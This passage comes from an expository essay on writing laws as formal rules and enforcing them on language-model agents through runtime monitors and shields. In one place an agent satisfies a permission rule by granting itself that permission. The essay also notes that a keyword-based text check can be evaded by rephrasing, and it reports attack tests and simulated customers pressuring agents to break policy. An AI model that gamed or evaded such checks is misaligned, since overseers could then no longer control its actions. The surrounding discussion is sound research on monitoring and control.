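All six models scored between 77% and 79% on deliveries, so using a larger model made almost no difference. The similar scores probably mean the models made many of the same mistakes.

The comparison favours TRAC somewhat, because the reference answers came from the same monitor given perfect labels. A judge that interpreted an English rule slightly differently would have lost points. The predicates were also much easier to judge than those in a ban on manipulation, since there is rarely any doubt about whether an action loads package 3.

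In a further experiment, Alamdari and colleagues tested order on its own. They generated traces of random observations, such as a red oval next to a deer, and asked models whether event A occurred and event B followed at some later step. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Smaller models began to fail when A and B were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy fell to nearly 50% as the gap grew towards 1,000. Frontier models handled this rule well, but their accuracy declined in the same way on a rule with 16 alternative sequences of events. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20 and as each step described more objects. Rewording the rules more precisely, or adding the formula, did not reliably help.

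These models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools. Newer models can probably handle longer gaps, and a model that can run code could write its own monitor. But the split makes sense even if models are good at this, because once the labels are right, a short program can check their order without error and with almost no compute.

TRAC can also act before a violation. In this mode it samples possible continuations of the next three steps and estimates how likely a violation is. If the risk exceeds a threshold, it uses one of three interventions:

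- generate five candidate outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations
- add a reminder to the prompt, based on the part of the rule that remains to be satisfied
- hand the step to a copy of the model that has instructions only to follow the rules.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times per simulation. For every combination of agent model and simulation, at least one intervention reduced violations, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. Other interventions may have failed in some settings, so a provider would have to test them on its own system. The method also reduces violations without ruling them out.

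### Splitting a clause by kind of evidence

TRAC treats every label as equally certain, whether a program read it from a database or it is a language model's judgement about a sentence. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of label by splitting each policy clause into a spatial part (where things and data may go), a temporal part (in what order and by when) and a text-semantic part (what a piece of text means).

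The main example is an agent that plans medical evacuations. An aircraft under a protective medical marking may not carry anything outside its medical function. The agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft. The structured field in the list still reads "cargo", but the free text next to it mentions ammunition. No single step breaks the rule. To detect the violation, a system must determine that the aircraft has crossed the front line, that it received the marking earlier and still has it, and that the text describes ammunition.

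Each part gives one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The system's overall verdict is the worst one given by any part. Here "presumably" means that the verdict rests on a fallible component, so a text check that guesses from wording can never produce a definite violation. In the logic that Amjad and colleagues describe, it means that later events could reverse the verdict. The operator decides whether a presumed violation blocks the action or goes to a human.

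A clause can also have guards, which are conditions that must be true before the clause applies. In the aircraft example, crossing the front line is a guard because it is lawful in itself. Bans often have guards too. For example, "at work or in education" would be a natural guard for the ban on emotion inference.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the design on nine attacks and nine harmless runs:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeed | Harmless runs blocked |
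|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one part | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Best pair of parts | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, presumed violations go to a human | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, presumed violations blocked | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Separate check on each tool call, with no memory | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The researchers designed only nine attacks, and they designed them against their own rules. They also generated 400 random variations, and the full system missed no attack and blocked no harmless run. This is good evidence that the result holds when details change, but the variations came from the same families of attack. The text-semantic part is only a fixed list of words, so an attacker could get past it by rephrasing. The experiment therefore supports splitting and recombining clauses, but it provides almost no evidence that software can make the judgements about meaning.

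Another of their tests shows why those judgements have to happen at runtime. The researchers removed the text-semantic part and gave the other two parts correct labels in advance. For an agent that handled personal data under the EU's data protection law, this stopped every attack. In the evacuation scenario, a third of the attacks still succeeded, partly because nobody can label a summary before the agent writes it. Most of what a general-purpose system produces is also text that nobody can label in advance.

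The design still depends heavily on the labels. The text-semantic part runs first and labels the sensitive records for the other parts. If it misses a record, the spatial and temporal checks won't protect it.

### Five kinds of predicate

Predicates differ in what it takes to decide them. The table goes from the easiest to the hardest:

| What decides the predicate | Example | Syntactic check? |
|---|---|---|
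| Form of the data | The output has a field named "emotion" | Yes |
| A recorded field | The account type is "workplace" | Yes |
| Context of use | The person speaking is at work | No, unless someone records it |
| Meaning of an utterance | The message states that an employee is angry | No |
| Effect on a person, compared with what would have happened otherwise | The message made a customer buy something they would not have bought without it | No |

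A program can decide the first two kinds, but its answer about a recorded field is reliable only if the record is. Kekatos and colleagues found that their agent could satisfy a rule requiring permission to release data by granting itself that permission. They fixed this by recording who issued each permission and ignoring any that came from the agent.

Context is a matter of fact, but the trace usually doesn't record it. An audio file, for example, doesn't show whether the speaker is an employee or a friend of the account holder. A system can ask the customer and record the answer, but the customer may not answer truthfully.

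The meaning of an utterance can at least be judged from the trace. Two careful readers can compare their judgements of the same message, and a provider can measure how often a labeller agrees with them. Meaning depends on tone, irony and earlier messages, so a fixed pattern of words can't reliably identify it.

The effect on a person is harder still to determine, because even a complete and perfectly labelled trace doesn't show what the customer would have bought after a different message. Estimating that requires comparing many conversations, ideally by randomly assigning customers to different versions of the assistant. A requirement that compares traces in this way is called a hyperproperty, and no monitor that reads one conversation at a time can check it.

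The share of a rulebook that falls in the easy rows depends on the system. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the rules in three benchmarks for agents with specific jobs, such as airline customer service. They found that ordinary programmed checks could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the arguments of tool calls. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent to help if any part of the flight has already been flown, which a program can look up.

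The results for general-purpose systems are much worse. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirements. Some gave only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". The benchmarks that did have verifiable rules were all for agents with specific jobs. Behavioural bans on general-purpose systems are closer to the vague goals, because their writers had no particular set of tools in mind.

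Providers can sometimes redesign a product to turn a hard predicate into an easy one. The shopping assistant could show products only through a tool that looks up each seller in a list of sponsors and adds the disclosure automatically. Both predicates in the sponsorship rule would then be recorded fields. Strong guarantees are possible when every predicate is a recorded tool call. For example, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) contains a proof that every run its system allows to finish normally complies with the specification. The shopping assistant could still praise the Hotel Miramar in ordinary text without calling the tool, so the provider would need a labeller for recommendations made that way, but most sponsored recommendations would no longer depend on it.

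### How label errors add up

A labeller judges each turn separately, so a small error rate per turn can become a large one per conversation. Suppose a rule has the form "never p" and the labeller wrongly reports p in 1% of compliant turns. If errors are independent, the probability of no false alarm in a compliant conversation of n turns is 0.99ⁿ. For 50 turns this is about 0.61, so about 39% of compliant conversations of that length produce at least one false alarm.

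| Turns in the conversation | Compliant conversations with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

In the earlier example of a million voice assistant sessions a day, the check would flag about 395,000 compliant sessions instead of 10,000 if the 1% false alarm rate applied to each turn and every session had 50 turns. To get back to 1% per session, the provider would need a labeller that raises a false alarm only about once in 5,000 turns. Extra rules make this worse, because the labeller can also be wrong about each new predicate at every turn.

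The growing chance of a labelling error over many turns can also cause the monitor to miss violations. Under the sponsorship rule, the check ends as soon as one turn is labelled as a disclosure, even if the label is wrong. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of turns as disclosures, and the assistant makes its first undisclosed recommendation at turn 50, there is a 39% chance that the monitor has already reported "satisfied" and will miss it.

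A labeller's errors are often not independent. A labeller that misreads sarcasm will probably do so throughout a conversation with a sarcastic customer. With an average error rate of 1% per turn, the share of compliant 50-turn conversations with a false alarm could be anywhere between 1% and 50%. It is 1% if the errors fill every turn of the conversations they occur in, and 50% if no conversation has more than one error. Suppose 5% of customers speak in a way that confuses the labeller in a fifth of their turns, and it makes no mistakes with anyone else. The average error rate is still 1% per turn, but only about 5% of conversations have a false alarm.

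For the provider's reviewers, that is an improvement on 39%. But almost every long conversation with those customers would raise an alarm, about ten times on average. If they share a dialect or a disability, the check would discriminate against them, and the provider could not tell from an overall error rate of 1%.

Correlated errors also weaken the most obvious remedy, a majority vote among several labellers. If three labellers each make errors in 1% of turns, independently of one another, the majority is wrong in about 0.03% of turns, and only about 1.5% of compliant 50-turn conversations raise a false alarm. If all three make the same mistakes, voting does not reduce the error rate. In the delivery puzzle, six models of very different sizes had almost the same accuracy, which is a reason to expect at least some shared mistakes. Correlation also makes repeated violations easier to miss.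 A labeller that misses half of all violations would miss five in a row only 3% of the time if its errors were independent, but up to half the time if they were not.

A provider can avoid assuming independence by measuring errors over whole conversations. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step where a safety score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using complete, labelled conversations, so that the share of safe conversations with any alarm stays below a chosen limit. This measurement already includes any correlations within those conversations. Under one of their methods, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 such conversations, even if none of the safe ones raises a false alarm.

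When Schirmer and colleagues tried this on conversations in which people deliberately provoked a model into harmful answers, false alarms stayed within the limits, but the monitor detected fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations because the classifier that supplied the scores could not separate them well enough from the safe ones. The guarantee on false alarms also holds only if later conversations resemble those in the collection. A provider that adds a new language, or whose customers start using the assistant for a new purpose, would need to collect new conversations and reset the threshold.

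## What happened when other laws were written as formal rules?

Researchers have been writing laws as logical formulas since the 1980s. They had to split real statutes into predicates, including the exceptions and vague terms, so their results give some idea of what to expect from formalising bans on AI behaviour. On the whole, the logic worked well. It was harder to establish whether the predicates were true and to make sure that the formulas matched the law.

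### US health privacy law

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how hospitals, insurers and others use and share patients' records. In *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) translated the parts of HIPAA that deal with sending information into formal rules, along with the matching parts of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law. The translation is about 120 pages long, including the legal text and explanations. It leaves out sections that make only abstract demands, such as a duty to develop security standards.

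Their logic, PrivacyLFP, adds clock times and variables for people, messages and kinds of information to the usual temporal operators. Some clauses of a privacy law permit a transmission (P) and others restrict it (N). A transmission is lawful if at least one permission covers it and it satisfies every restriction:

lawful = (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ …)

HIPAA has 58 permissions, 7 restrictions and 19 exceptions, and it forbids whatever it doesn't permit. The financial law has no explicit permissions and, like behavioural bans, allows whatever it doesn't forbid.

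One HIPAA clause lets a hospital send a dead patient's information to the police if it suspects that a crime caused the death. DeYoung and colleagues wrote the clause as a formula with six conditions: the sender is an organisation that HIPAA covers, the recipient is a law enforcement official, the patient is dead, the data is health information, the purpose is to report the death, and the hospital suspects a crime. The last condition is a predicate that they named but didn't define, so a human has to decide whether it is true.

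The translation also exposed what they consider a loophole in the financial law. Under one clause, an unaffiliated company that receives customer data from a bank may pass it to a second company only if the bank could lawfully have given it to that second company directly. But the clause restricts only companies that received the data from a bank, so it doesn't stop the second company from passing the data to anyone else.

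### Auditing with an incomplete log

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, wrote an algorithm that checks as much of such a formula as the records allow and returns the rest to a human auditor. One of their examples is based on HIPAA's rule about patients who ask for their own records. The records department must reply as soon as is feasible, and within 30 days. In the notation used for the sponsorship rule, this is roughly

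G(r → (¬f U (a ∧ m)))

with four predicates:

- r: a patient requests information
- f: it is feasible to reply now
- a: the records department sends the patient a message, at most 30 days after the request
- m: the message contains the requested information

A program can find r and a in the log. Garg and colleagues classify f and m as subjective because "feasible" has no mechanical definition and the message may be free text.

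The algorithm marks each predicate as true, false or unknown. It fills in the known values, simplifies the formula and returns what is left. This resembles formula progression, except that here facts about the past can be unknown too. Suppose the log has entries for days 1, 3, 7 and 11:

| Day | What the log shows | What remains to be checked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Alice requests her medical record | The records department replies to Alice by day 33, and could not feasibly have replied earlier |
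| 11 | Bob, from the records department, sends Alice a message | The message contains her record, and a reply was not feasible on day 3 or day 7 (or a later reply, by day 33, meets the rule) |

The auditor now has to read one message and ask about two dates. If the log were complete and showed no message to Alice by day 33, the algorithm would report a violation without human input, because *a* would be false on every relevant day.

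Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, that the remaining formula is equivalent to the original on any later version of the log, and that it contains only predicates the log leaves unknown. Their implementation in *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) was fast enough for practical use when tested on simulated hospital logs, so computing time is probably not the obstacle.

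The obstacle is the number of subjective predicates. The HIPAA formulas contain 881 predicates, counting repeats, and 578 of them are subjective. Garg and colleagues estimate that hospitals could make 402 of those checkable with modest design work, such as standard message formats, which would leave 176. The 84 clauses would then divide as follows:

| Share of the clause's predicates that a program could check | Clauses |
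|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but under 80% | 29 |
| Some, but under 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

So a program could check 80% of the predicates but completely settle only 20% of the clauses. A single unknown predicate can leave a verdict open, though not always, as the missing reply to Alice shows. These percentages are estimates from reading the formulas, and they weight clauses equally, whether a hospital applies them every hour or once a decade. Many of the "checkable" predicates rely on tags that the sender attaches to a message, and those tags may be wrong.

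DeYoung and colleagues sorted the same 84 clauses by the human effort each disclosure would need. They estimated that 47 would need at most a small effort from a trained non-expert, and that the other 37 would need medical or legal experts.

They also describe a way to settle in advance whether a predicate holds. HIPAA allows a hospital to disclose directory information, such as which ward a patient is in, for directory purposes. If staff at the information desk can see only the directory and answer only directory requests, every disclosure they make has the right purpose, and nobody needs to check each one. This is a good design control, but it depends on the desk having a single job.

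### Rules about purpose

Many privacy rules allow the use of data only for certain purposes, or forbid it for others. The medical and safety exception to the ban on emotion inference also depends on purpose. Software usually handles such rules by labelling each request with a purpose. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) criticises this practice because the labels have no meaning beyond their names. A program can easily check that a request is labelled "treatment", but that check doesn't establish why an employee opened the file.

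In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) propose that an action counts as being for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor can then ask whether someone who cared only about that purpose would ever have acted this way.

In their example, a doctor takes an X-ray and sends it for a special analysis to a private practice that the doctor owns. In the auditor's model, the X-ray is clear enough for a diagnosis with probability 0.9 and needs the analysis with probability 0.1. The analysis succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points, and each step of delay multiplies its value by γ, a number slightly less than 1.

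If the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12 and sending the X-ray away first reduces this to 12γ, so a doctor who cared only about treatment would never send it. If the X-ray is unclear, sending it is worth 0.8 × 12γ = 9.6γ on average and doing nothing is worth zero, so the same doctor would send it.

An auditor who finds that the doctor sent a clear X-ray can conclude that the doctor did not send it only for treatment. If the X-ray was unclear, the log is consistent with either treatment or earning money for the practice, so the auditor cannot tell which the doctor planned.

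| Rule | The log fits no plan for the named purpose | The log fits such a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Violation | Undecided |
| Never for profit | Compliance | Undecided |

An audit can therefore prove that someone broke an "only for" rule, but Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that someone followed one. They don't think this matters much, since a doctor whose every action fits a treatment plan is doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. For "never for" rules, they suggest that auditors focus on actions that fit the forbidden purpose but no permitted one.

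An auditor can trust the word "violation" in this table only as far as the model behind it, because someone has to supply the probabilities and the points.

The test also assumes that people plan perfectly. A doctor who honestly misread a clear X-ray and sent it for analysis would fail the test. People also often have several purposes at once, and Tschantz and colleagues handle only some of those cases.

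### Enforcing the GDPR while a system runs

An audit finds violations afterwards. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, want to prevent them, using the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as their test case. The system reports its actions to a program called an enforcer, which can block some actions and order others. An event might record that a website is using Alice's birthday for advertising. One of their example rules is that any use of personal data needs earlier consent:

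G(uses(app, data, user, purpose) → once consent(user, app, purpose))

The rule applies to every app, item of data, user and purpose. In it, "once" means "now or at some earlier point". The enforcer can guarantee compliance if the system sends it a permission request before each use.

An enforcer can enforce more rules if it can take actions itself as well as halt the assistant. If a rule says a customer must be put through to a human within 60 seconds, halting the assistant won't achieve that, but an enforcer with its own access to the telephone system could transfer the call. Similarly, an enforcer that can delete records itself can meet a deadline for deletion.

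The consent formula is only an introductory example, but it shows how easily a formula can differ from the law. Under the formula, a single consent permits the use forever, whereas the GDPR lets people withdraw consent. The formula would also block some uses that the GDPR allows without consent, such as those needed to perform a contract. The purpose is again a label that the system itself reports.

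Hublet and colleagues list what a usable specification needs, and who can check it:

| Requirement | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|
| An enforcer can keep the system compliant at all times | A program |
| The system reports its actions and obeys the enforcer | Technical experts |
| The formula and its terms match the law | Mainly legal experts |
| Lawyers and engineers can understand the formula | Both |

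Their case study started from DAPRECO, a collection of over 900 formulas that covers most of the GDPR. They found and corrected several inaccuracies in it, and converted individual provisions into a form that their tool can enforce. No legal experts took part, so the corrections still need a lawyer's review.

### Traffic law

Traffic law looks easier to formalise, because a car's sensors record positions and speeds. Maierhofer, Althoff and colleagues translated German motorway rules into temporal logic in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), drawing on court decisions as well as the regulations. Many of the terms were vague, so the team had to define them numerically.

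For example, German drivers must keep enough distance to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. The gap must cover the distance driven during the reaction time, plus any difference between the two cars' braking distances. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with equally good brakes, a reaction time of one second requires a gap of 30 metres, and half a second requires 15. If the car in front can brake at 8 m/s² and the one behind at 6 m/s², the one-second gap grows to about 49 metres. The regulation doesn't specify reaction times or braking rates, but a monitor needs both to calculate the required gap.

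Numbers work fairly well here because stopping depends on reaction times and brakes, which engineers can measure. The same regulation forbids hard braking without a compelling reason. An engineer can set a threshold for "hard" but can't determine by measurement which reasons are compelling.

### Article 5 in deontic logic

In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) encoded the first three bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, which cover manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities and social scoring. They used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Its main operator, O(p), means that p ought to be the case. The logic can represent a violation as a case where O(p) is true but p is false.

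Some duties arise only after a violation. For instance, providers must make high-risk systems comply with the Act, and a provider whose system doesn't comply must correct or withdraw it. Standard deontic logic produces contradictions in such cases, so Lawniczak and Benzmüller used a version with conditional obligations.

Their rule on manipulation is roughly that a system ought to be prohibited if it uses a subliminal technique, results in harm and is meant to distort behaviour. They then described an example system and used the proof assistant Isabelle to check whether a prohibition followed. Isabelle automatically found a proof that it did. When they left out some of the facts, Isabelle found a counterexample instead.

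The reasoning is correct, but all the facts about the example system were assumptions. The encoding doesn't help a provider find out whether a real system has the purpose of distorting behaviour. The predicates also describe whole systems, while a general-purpose chatbot may manipulate one user and help a thousand others, so a monitor would need predicates about messages and conversations.

The encoding also differs from the Act. It counts only physical and psychological harm, while the Act covers any significant harm, so a chatbot that persuaded people to give away their savings might escape the rule. The encoding also bans social scoring only by systems that public authorities use or that others use on their behalf, but the Act has no such limit. Both restrictions appeared in the Commission's 2021 draft. These were first experiments, and the errors are easy to fix, but the proof assistant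 could not have detected them because the Act is not part of its input.

### Terms that are vague on purpose

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to doubt attempts to write laws as formal rules. He argued that legal rules have an "open texture", meaning that they apply clearly to standard cases and unclearly at the edges. In his best-known example, a rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought this was partly an advantage, because legislators can't foresee every case and would decide some of the unclear ones badly if they had to do it in advance.

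On this view, replacing "significant harm" with a loss of €500 creates a different ban rather than a more precise version of the original. The new ban would not cover a €400 loss that left someone unable to pay rent, and a company could design its product to make each user lose €499.

A formal rule can leave a vague term undefined. The formal version of the HIPAA clause on suspicious deaths leaves "suspects a crime" undefined but makes the other conditions explicit. A person then has to answer one specific question, and only when the other conditions hold. If courts change their reading of the term, nobody has to rewrite the formula.

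I think this reply succeeds for many clauses.

But formalizing a rule achieves little when the vague term is nearly the whole rule. Six HIPAA clauses contain nothing a program could check, and five of them consist of a single subjective predicate. In those five, the formula only labels the question that an auditor still has to answer.

The uncertainty can also lie in the structure of a rule rather than in a single predicate. HIPAA lets a hospital send data to a health authority for the purpose of controlling a disease. DeYoung and colleagues could not determine whether the authority must then use the data only for that purpose or may use it for any lawful purpose. Each reading needs a different formula, so someone has to choose between them before any monitor can run.

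### Translation by language models

Experts take a long time to translate a law into formal rules by hand. Language models could do it faster, but they often got the meaning wrong in the benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report. Statutes add difficulties of their own, such as exceptions several sections away and terms that courts have redefined.

A program can check only some properties of a translated law, whoever translates it. It can confirm that the formula is grammatical, that an enforcer could enforce it, and that it doesn't contradict itself. The Article 5 encoding passed its tests even though it covered too few kinds of harm.

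Test cases with known legal outcomes would catch more of these errors. Before anyone writes the formula, lawyers could describe perhaps forty situations and decide which ones the law forbids. If one situation involved a private company whose social scores led to unjustified treatment, the encoding of Article 5 would fail to derive a prohibition, and the translator would know which condition to check.

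## How can a forbidden action be blocked before it happens?

Schneider's halting monitors stop a program when its next action would break a rule. Sometimes that is too late, because an earlier action that no rule forbids has already made the violation unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge. A shield blocks or replaces the earlier action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield is useful there because the program can't safely learn to avoid cliffs this way.

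### Safety games

To build a shield, an engineer needs a safety rule and a model of the environment. The model can be coarse and doesn't need probabilities, but it has to include everything the environment might do.

Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a controller for a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never fill up or run dry, and whenever the controller opens or closes the valve, it must leave it that way for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres wouldn't break the rule immediately, but 6 litres could flow in before the controller was allowed to close it again, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, a limit that an algorithm derives from the rule and the model of the tank.

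The same method works for the voice assistant. Suppose an employer has connected it to an analytics service that, while running, automatically writes emotion scores into staff records. The rule is that no emotion score may enter a staff record, which is narrower than the Article 5 ban on inferring workers' emotions even if nobody records them. The assistant can start the service, schedule a start for later, or do other work. It can't cancel a scheduled start, and a command to stop the service may arrive after the first score has been written.

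The algorithm treats this as a game in which the assistant and its environment take turns, and the environment wins if a score ever reaches a staff record.

| State when the assistant acts | What the service can do next | Can the assistant still guarantee compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Service off | Nothing | Yes, by leaving it off |
| Start scheduled | Start | No |
| Service running | Write a score | No |
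| Score in a staff record | Write more scores | No, this is the violation |

The algorithm works backwards from the violation. It begins with W₀, the set of all states except the last one in the table, and then repeats one step:

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ where the assistant has some action that keeps the game in Wₖ, whatever the environment does

The first pass removes "service running", because the service can write a score whatever the assistant does. The second pass removes "start scheduled", because the service can start, which leads to "service running". The third pass removes nothing, since an assistant that leaves the service off can do other work forever. The algorithm then stops, and the only remaining state, "service off", forms the winning region.

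The shield allows an action only if that action leads into the winning region whatever the environment does. It therefore blocks both starting the service and scheduling a start. It can't block the write, because the analytics service does the writing and the shield sits between the assistant and its tools.

In a system this small, an engineer could get the same result more simply by adding a rule against starting the service. But that rule would also block a harmless use if the assistant could turn emotion scoring off, so that the service reported only the length of each call. The algorithm would then find more safe states, and the shield would let the assistant start the service with scoring off but block it from turning scoring on while the service is running.

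Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield of this kind enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible: it blocks an action only if, under the model, the environment could then force a violation. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if that choice is unsafe. The second design also works for a finished system that has no information about the shield, so a company could use it with an AI model it rents.

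### When the model of the environment is wrong

Both proofs assume that the model is accurate. If water could flow into the tank at 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. If the analytics company released an update that started the service at the beginning of every call, "service off" would no longer be a safe state, and the shield would have no action to block.

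Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm counts the game as won for the system as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. This is mathematically reasonable because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, but the guarantee ends at that point. Such an event also proves the model wrong, so an operator could set the shield to raise an alarm when it happens.

A model can also make the shield too strict. If engineers don't know what a tool does and assume that it might do anything, the shield will block every call to it. This is a problem for providers of general-purpose AI, because deployers connect tools that the provider has never seen. The deployer or the maker of the tool would have to supply the part of the model that describes it.

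A strict shield also treats a one-in-a-million outcome the same as a certain one. Researchers have therefore developed probabilistic shields, such as those in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), for systems in which chance partly determines what happens next. These shields generally add probabilities to the model, calculate how likely a violation is after each action if the agent then behaves as safely as it can, and block the action if the risk is above a threshold.

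Suppose the analytics service has a filter that keeps emotion scores out of staff records in 98% of sessions. A strict shield would still stop the assistant from starting the service. A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 1% would also block the start, but one with a threshold of 5% would allow it, and about 20 of every 1,000 sessions would then put a score in a staff record. Article 5 contains no such threshold, so whoever sets one decides how often the system may break the rule. Small risks also add up over a series of actions, as labelling errors do over a conversation.

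Errors in a probabilistic model are harder to notice. If the model puts the risk at 0.5% and the true figure is 10%, the first violation will look like bad luck, because the model allows for it. Only a count over many sessions would reveal the mistake.

### A shield for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts mainly through tool calls. It usually has only a few dozen tools, which suits a safety game, but their arguments can be any text, and the rules for using the tools are usually written in ordinary language.

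*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for tool-calling agents. In its main example, a company's travel manual requires employees to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seats are left. Language models translate the manual into temporal logic and constraints on tool-call arguments. An algorithm then turns the temporal rules into a game between the agent, which chooses tool calls, and the environment, which chooses their results. In every state of the game, the algorithm marks the calls that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable.

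MENTOR also marks the calls that make progress, because blocking alone often doesn't help. An agent that learns only that a call is forbidden may keep trying it. When MENTOR blocks a booking, it returns the relevant rule and suggests the missing step, such as checking the distance first. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required booking is still open.

Anand and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it in compliance with the manual in all five runs. Adding the MENTOR shield to Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, raised the success rate from 51% to 72% on one set of 47 tasks and from 16% to 40% on 57 retail tasks. These are large improvements, but an agent that fails most of its retail tasks at this standard isn't ready to work alone. The shield also depends on a translation of the manual that Anand and colleagues don't guarantee to be correct,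 and on a language model that labels free-text tool results.

Other experiments also suggest that results depend heavily on what happens after a block. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a shield for an agent that must get confirmation before changing a file in a protected directory. After blocking a call, the shield prompts the model to choose again. With a small model of 3 billion parameters, the share of successful runs rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. By contrast, Dantas and colleagues report a study of customer service agents in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. A provider that reported only the 94% would give a misleading picture.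 The result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most findings in this field as very low.

### Checking tool calls without a game

Most safeguards for language-model agents don't solve a game. AgentSpec and Progent, which other researchers often use for comparison, check each tool call against a list of rules just before it runs. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, some conditions and a response, such as rejecting the call. Progent limits an agent's permissions, so that it can use only certain tools with certain arguments. A typical rule for such systems might forbid transfers above a fixed amount. These rules are easy to understand and cheap to check, but they mostly concern the current call. (AgentSpec can also express some rules about earlier events.)

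Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, applies its rules to the whole trace. The rules can require that an agent confirm a customer's identity before opening an order, or that a refund go to the original payment method or a gift card. When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and rules to a solver, a program that checks whether logical constraints can all be true together. The solver checks whether at least one continuation of the trace would satisfy every rule. If none would, Agent-C discards the call and makes the model generate another. It can return to the middle of an open-weight model's output, but it has to resend the request if the model runs on another company's servers.

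Its developers tested it on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays customers of a shop or an airline. These are the results for 115 ordinary shop tasks, with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as the agent:

| Safeguard | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% |
| DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call | 77% | 10% |
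| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% |

The 100% mostly confirms the proof, since Agent-C lets a run finish normally only if it complies with the formal rules. The last column is more informative because it shows that strict enforcement didn't stop the agent from working. On the airline tasks, however, the same model completed 36% with Agent-C and 39% with AgentSpec. The checks also increased the average time per ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

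In a harder test, simulated customers tried to get the shop's agent to break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 24% of these runs without a safeguard and in all of them with Agent-C. Even a stronger model, at least one from 2025, still needs a check on its tool calls.

For the rules that require the customer's consent, the developers added a tool that does nothing except record in the trace that the customer has confirmed an action. The solver can verify that this record comes before the action, but not that the customer really agreed.

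*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for agents. Many skills come with written rules that nothing enforces. In one example, an agent processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. It estimates the camera's motion, then uses the estimate to find moving objects without first doing a required check of the estimate. Every call looks normal, and the final file passes its format check. VIGIL detects the violation by following the estimate from one step to the next.

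Before each call, VIGIL turns each rule into one solver query about the trace so far. If the call would break a rule, VIGIL blocks it and identifies the step responsible. This works for prohibitions and for conditions that must be met before an action. VIGIL waits until the run ends to check duties that the agent could still fulfil later.

On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its reports were correct. The solver's results follow logically from its inputs, so the errors probably arise when VIGIL translates written rules or raw tool calls into formal terms. In 216 runs with published skills, it found 34 confirmed violations, one of which exposed a defect in NVIDIA's specifications that the company acknowledged. VIGIL can't check what happens inside a script if no tool call reveals it.

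### Contracts and predicted risk

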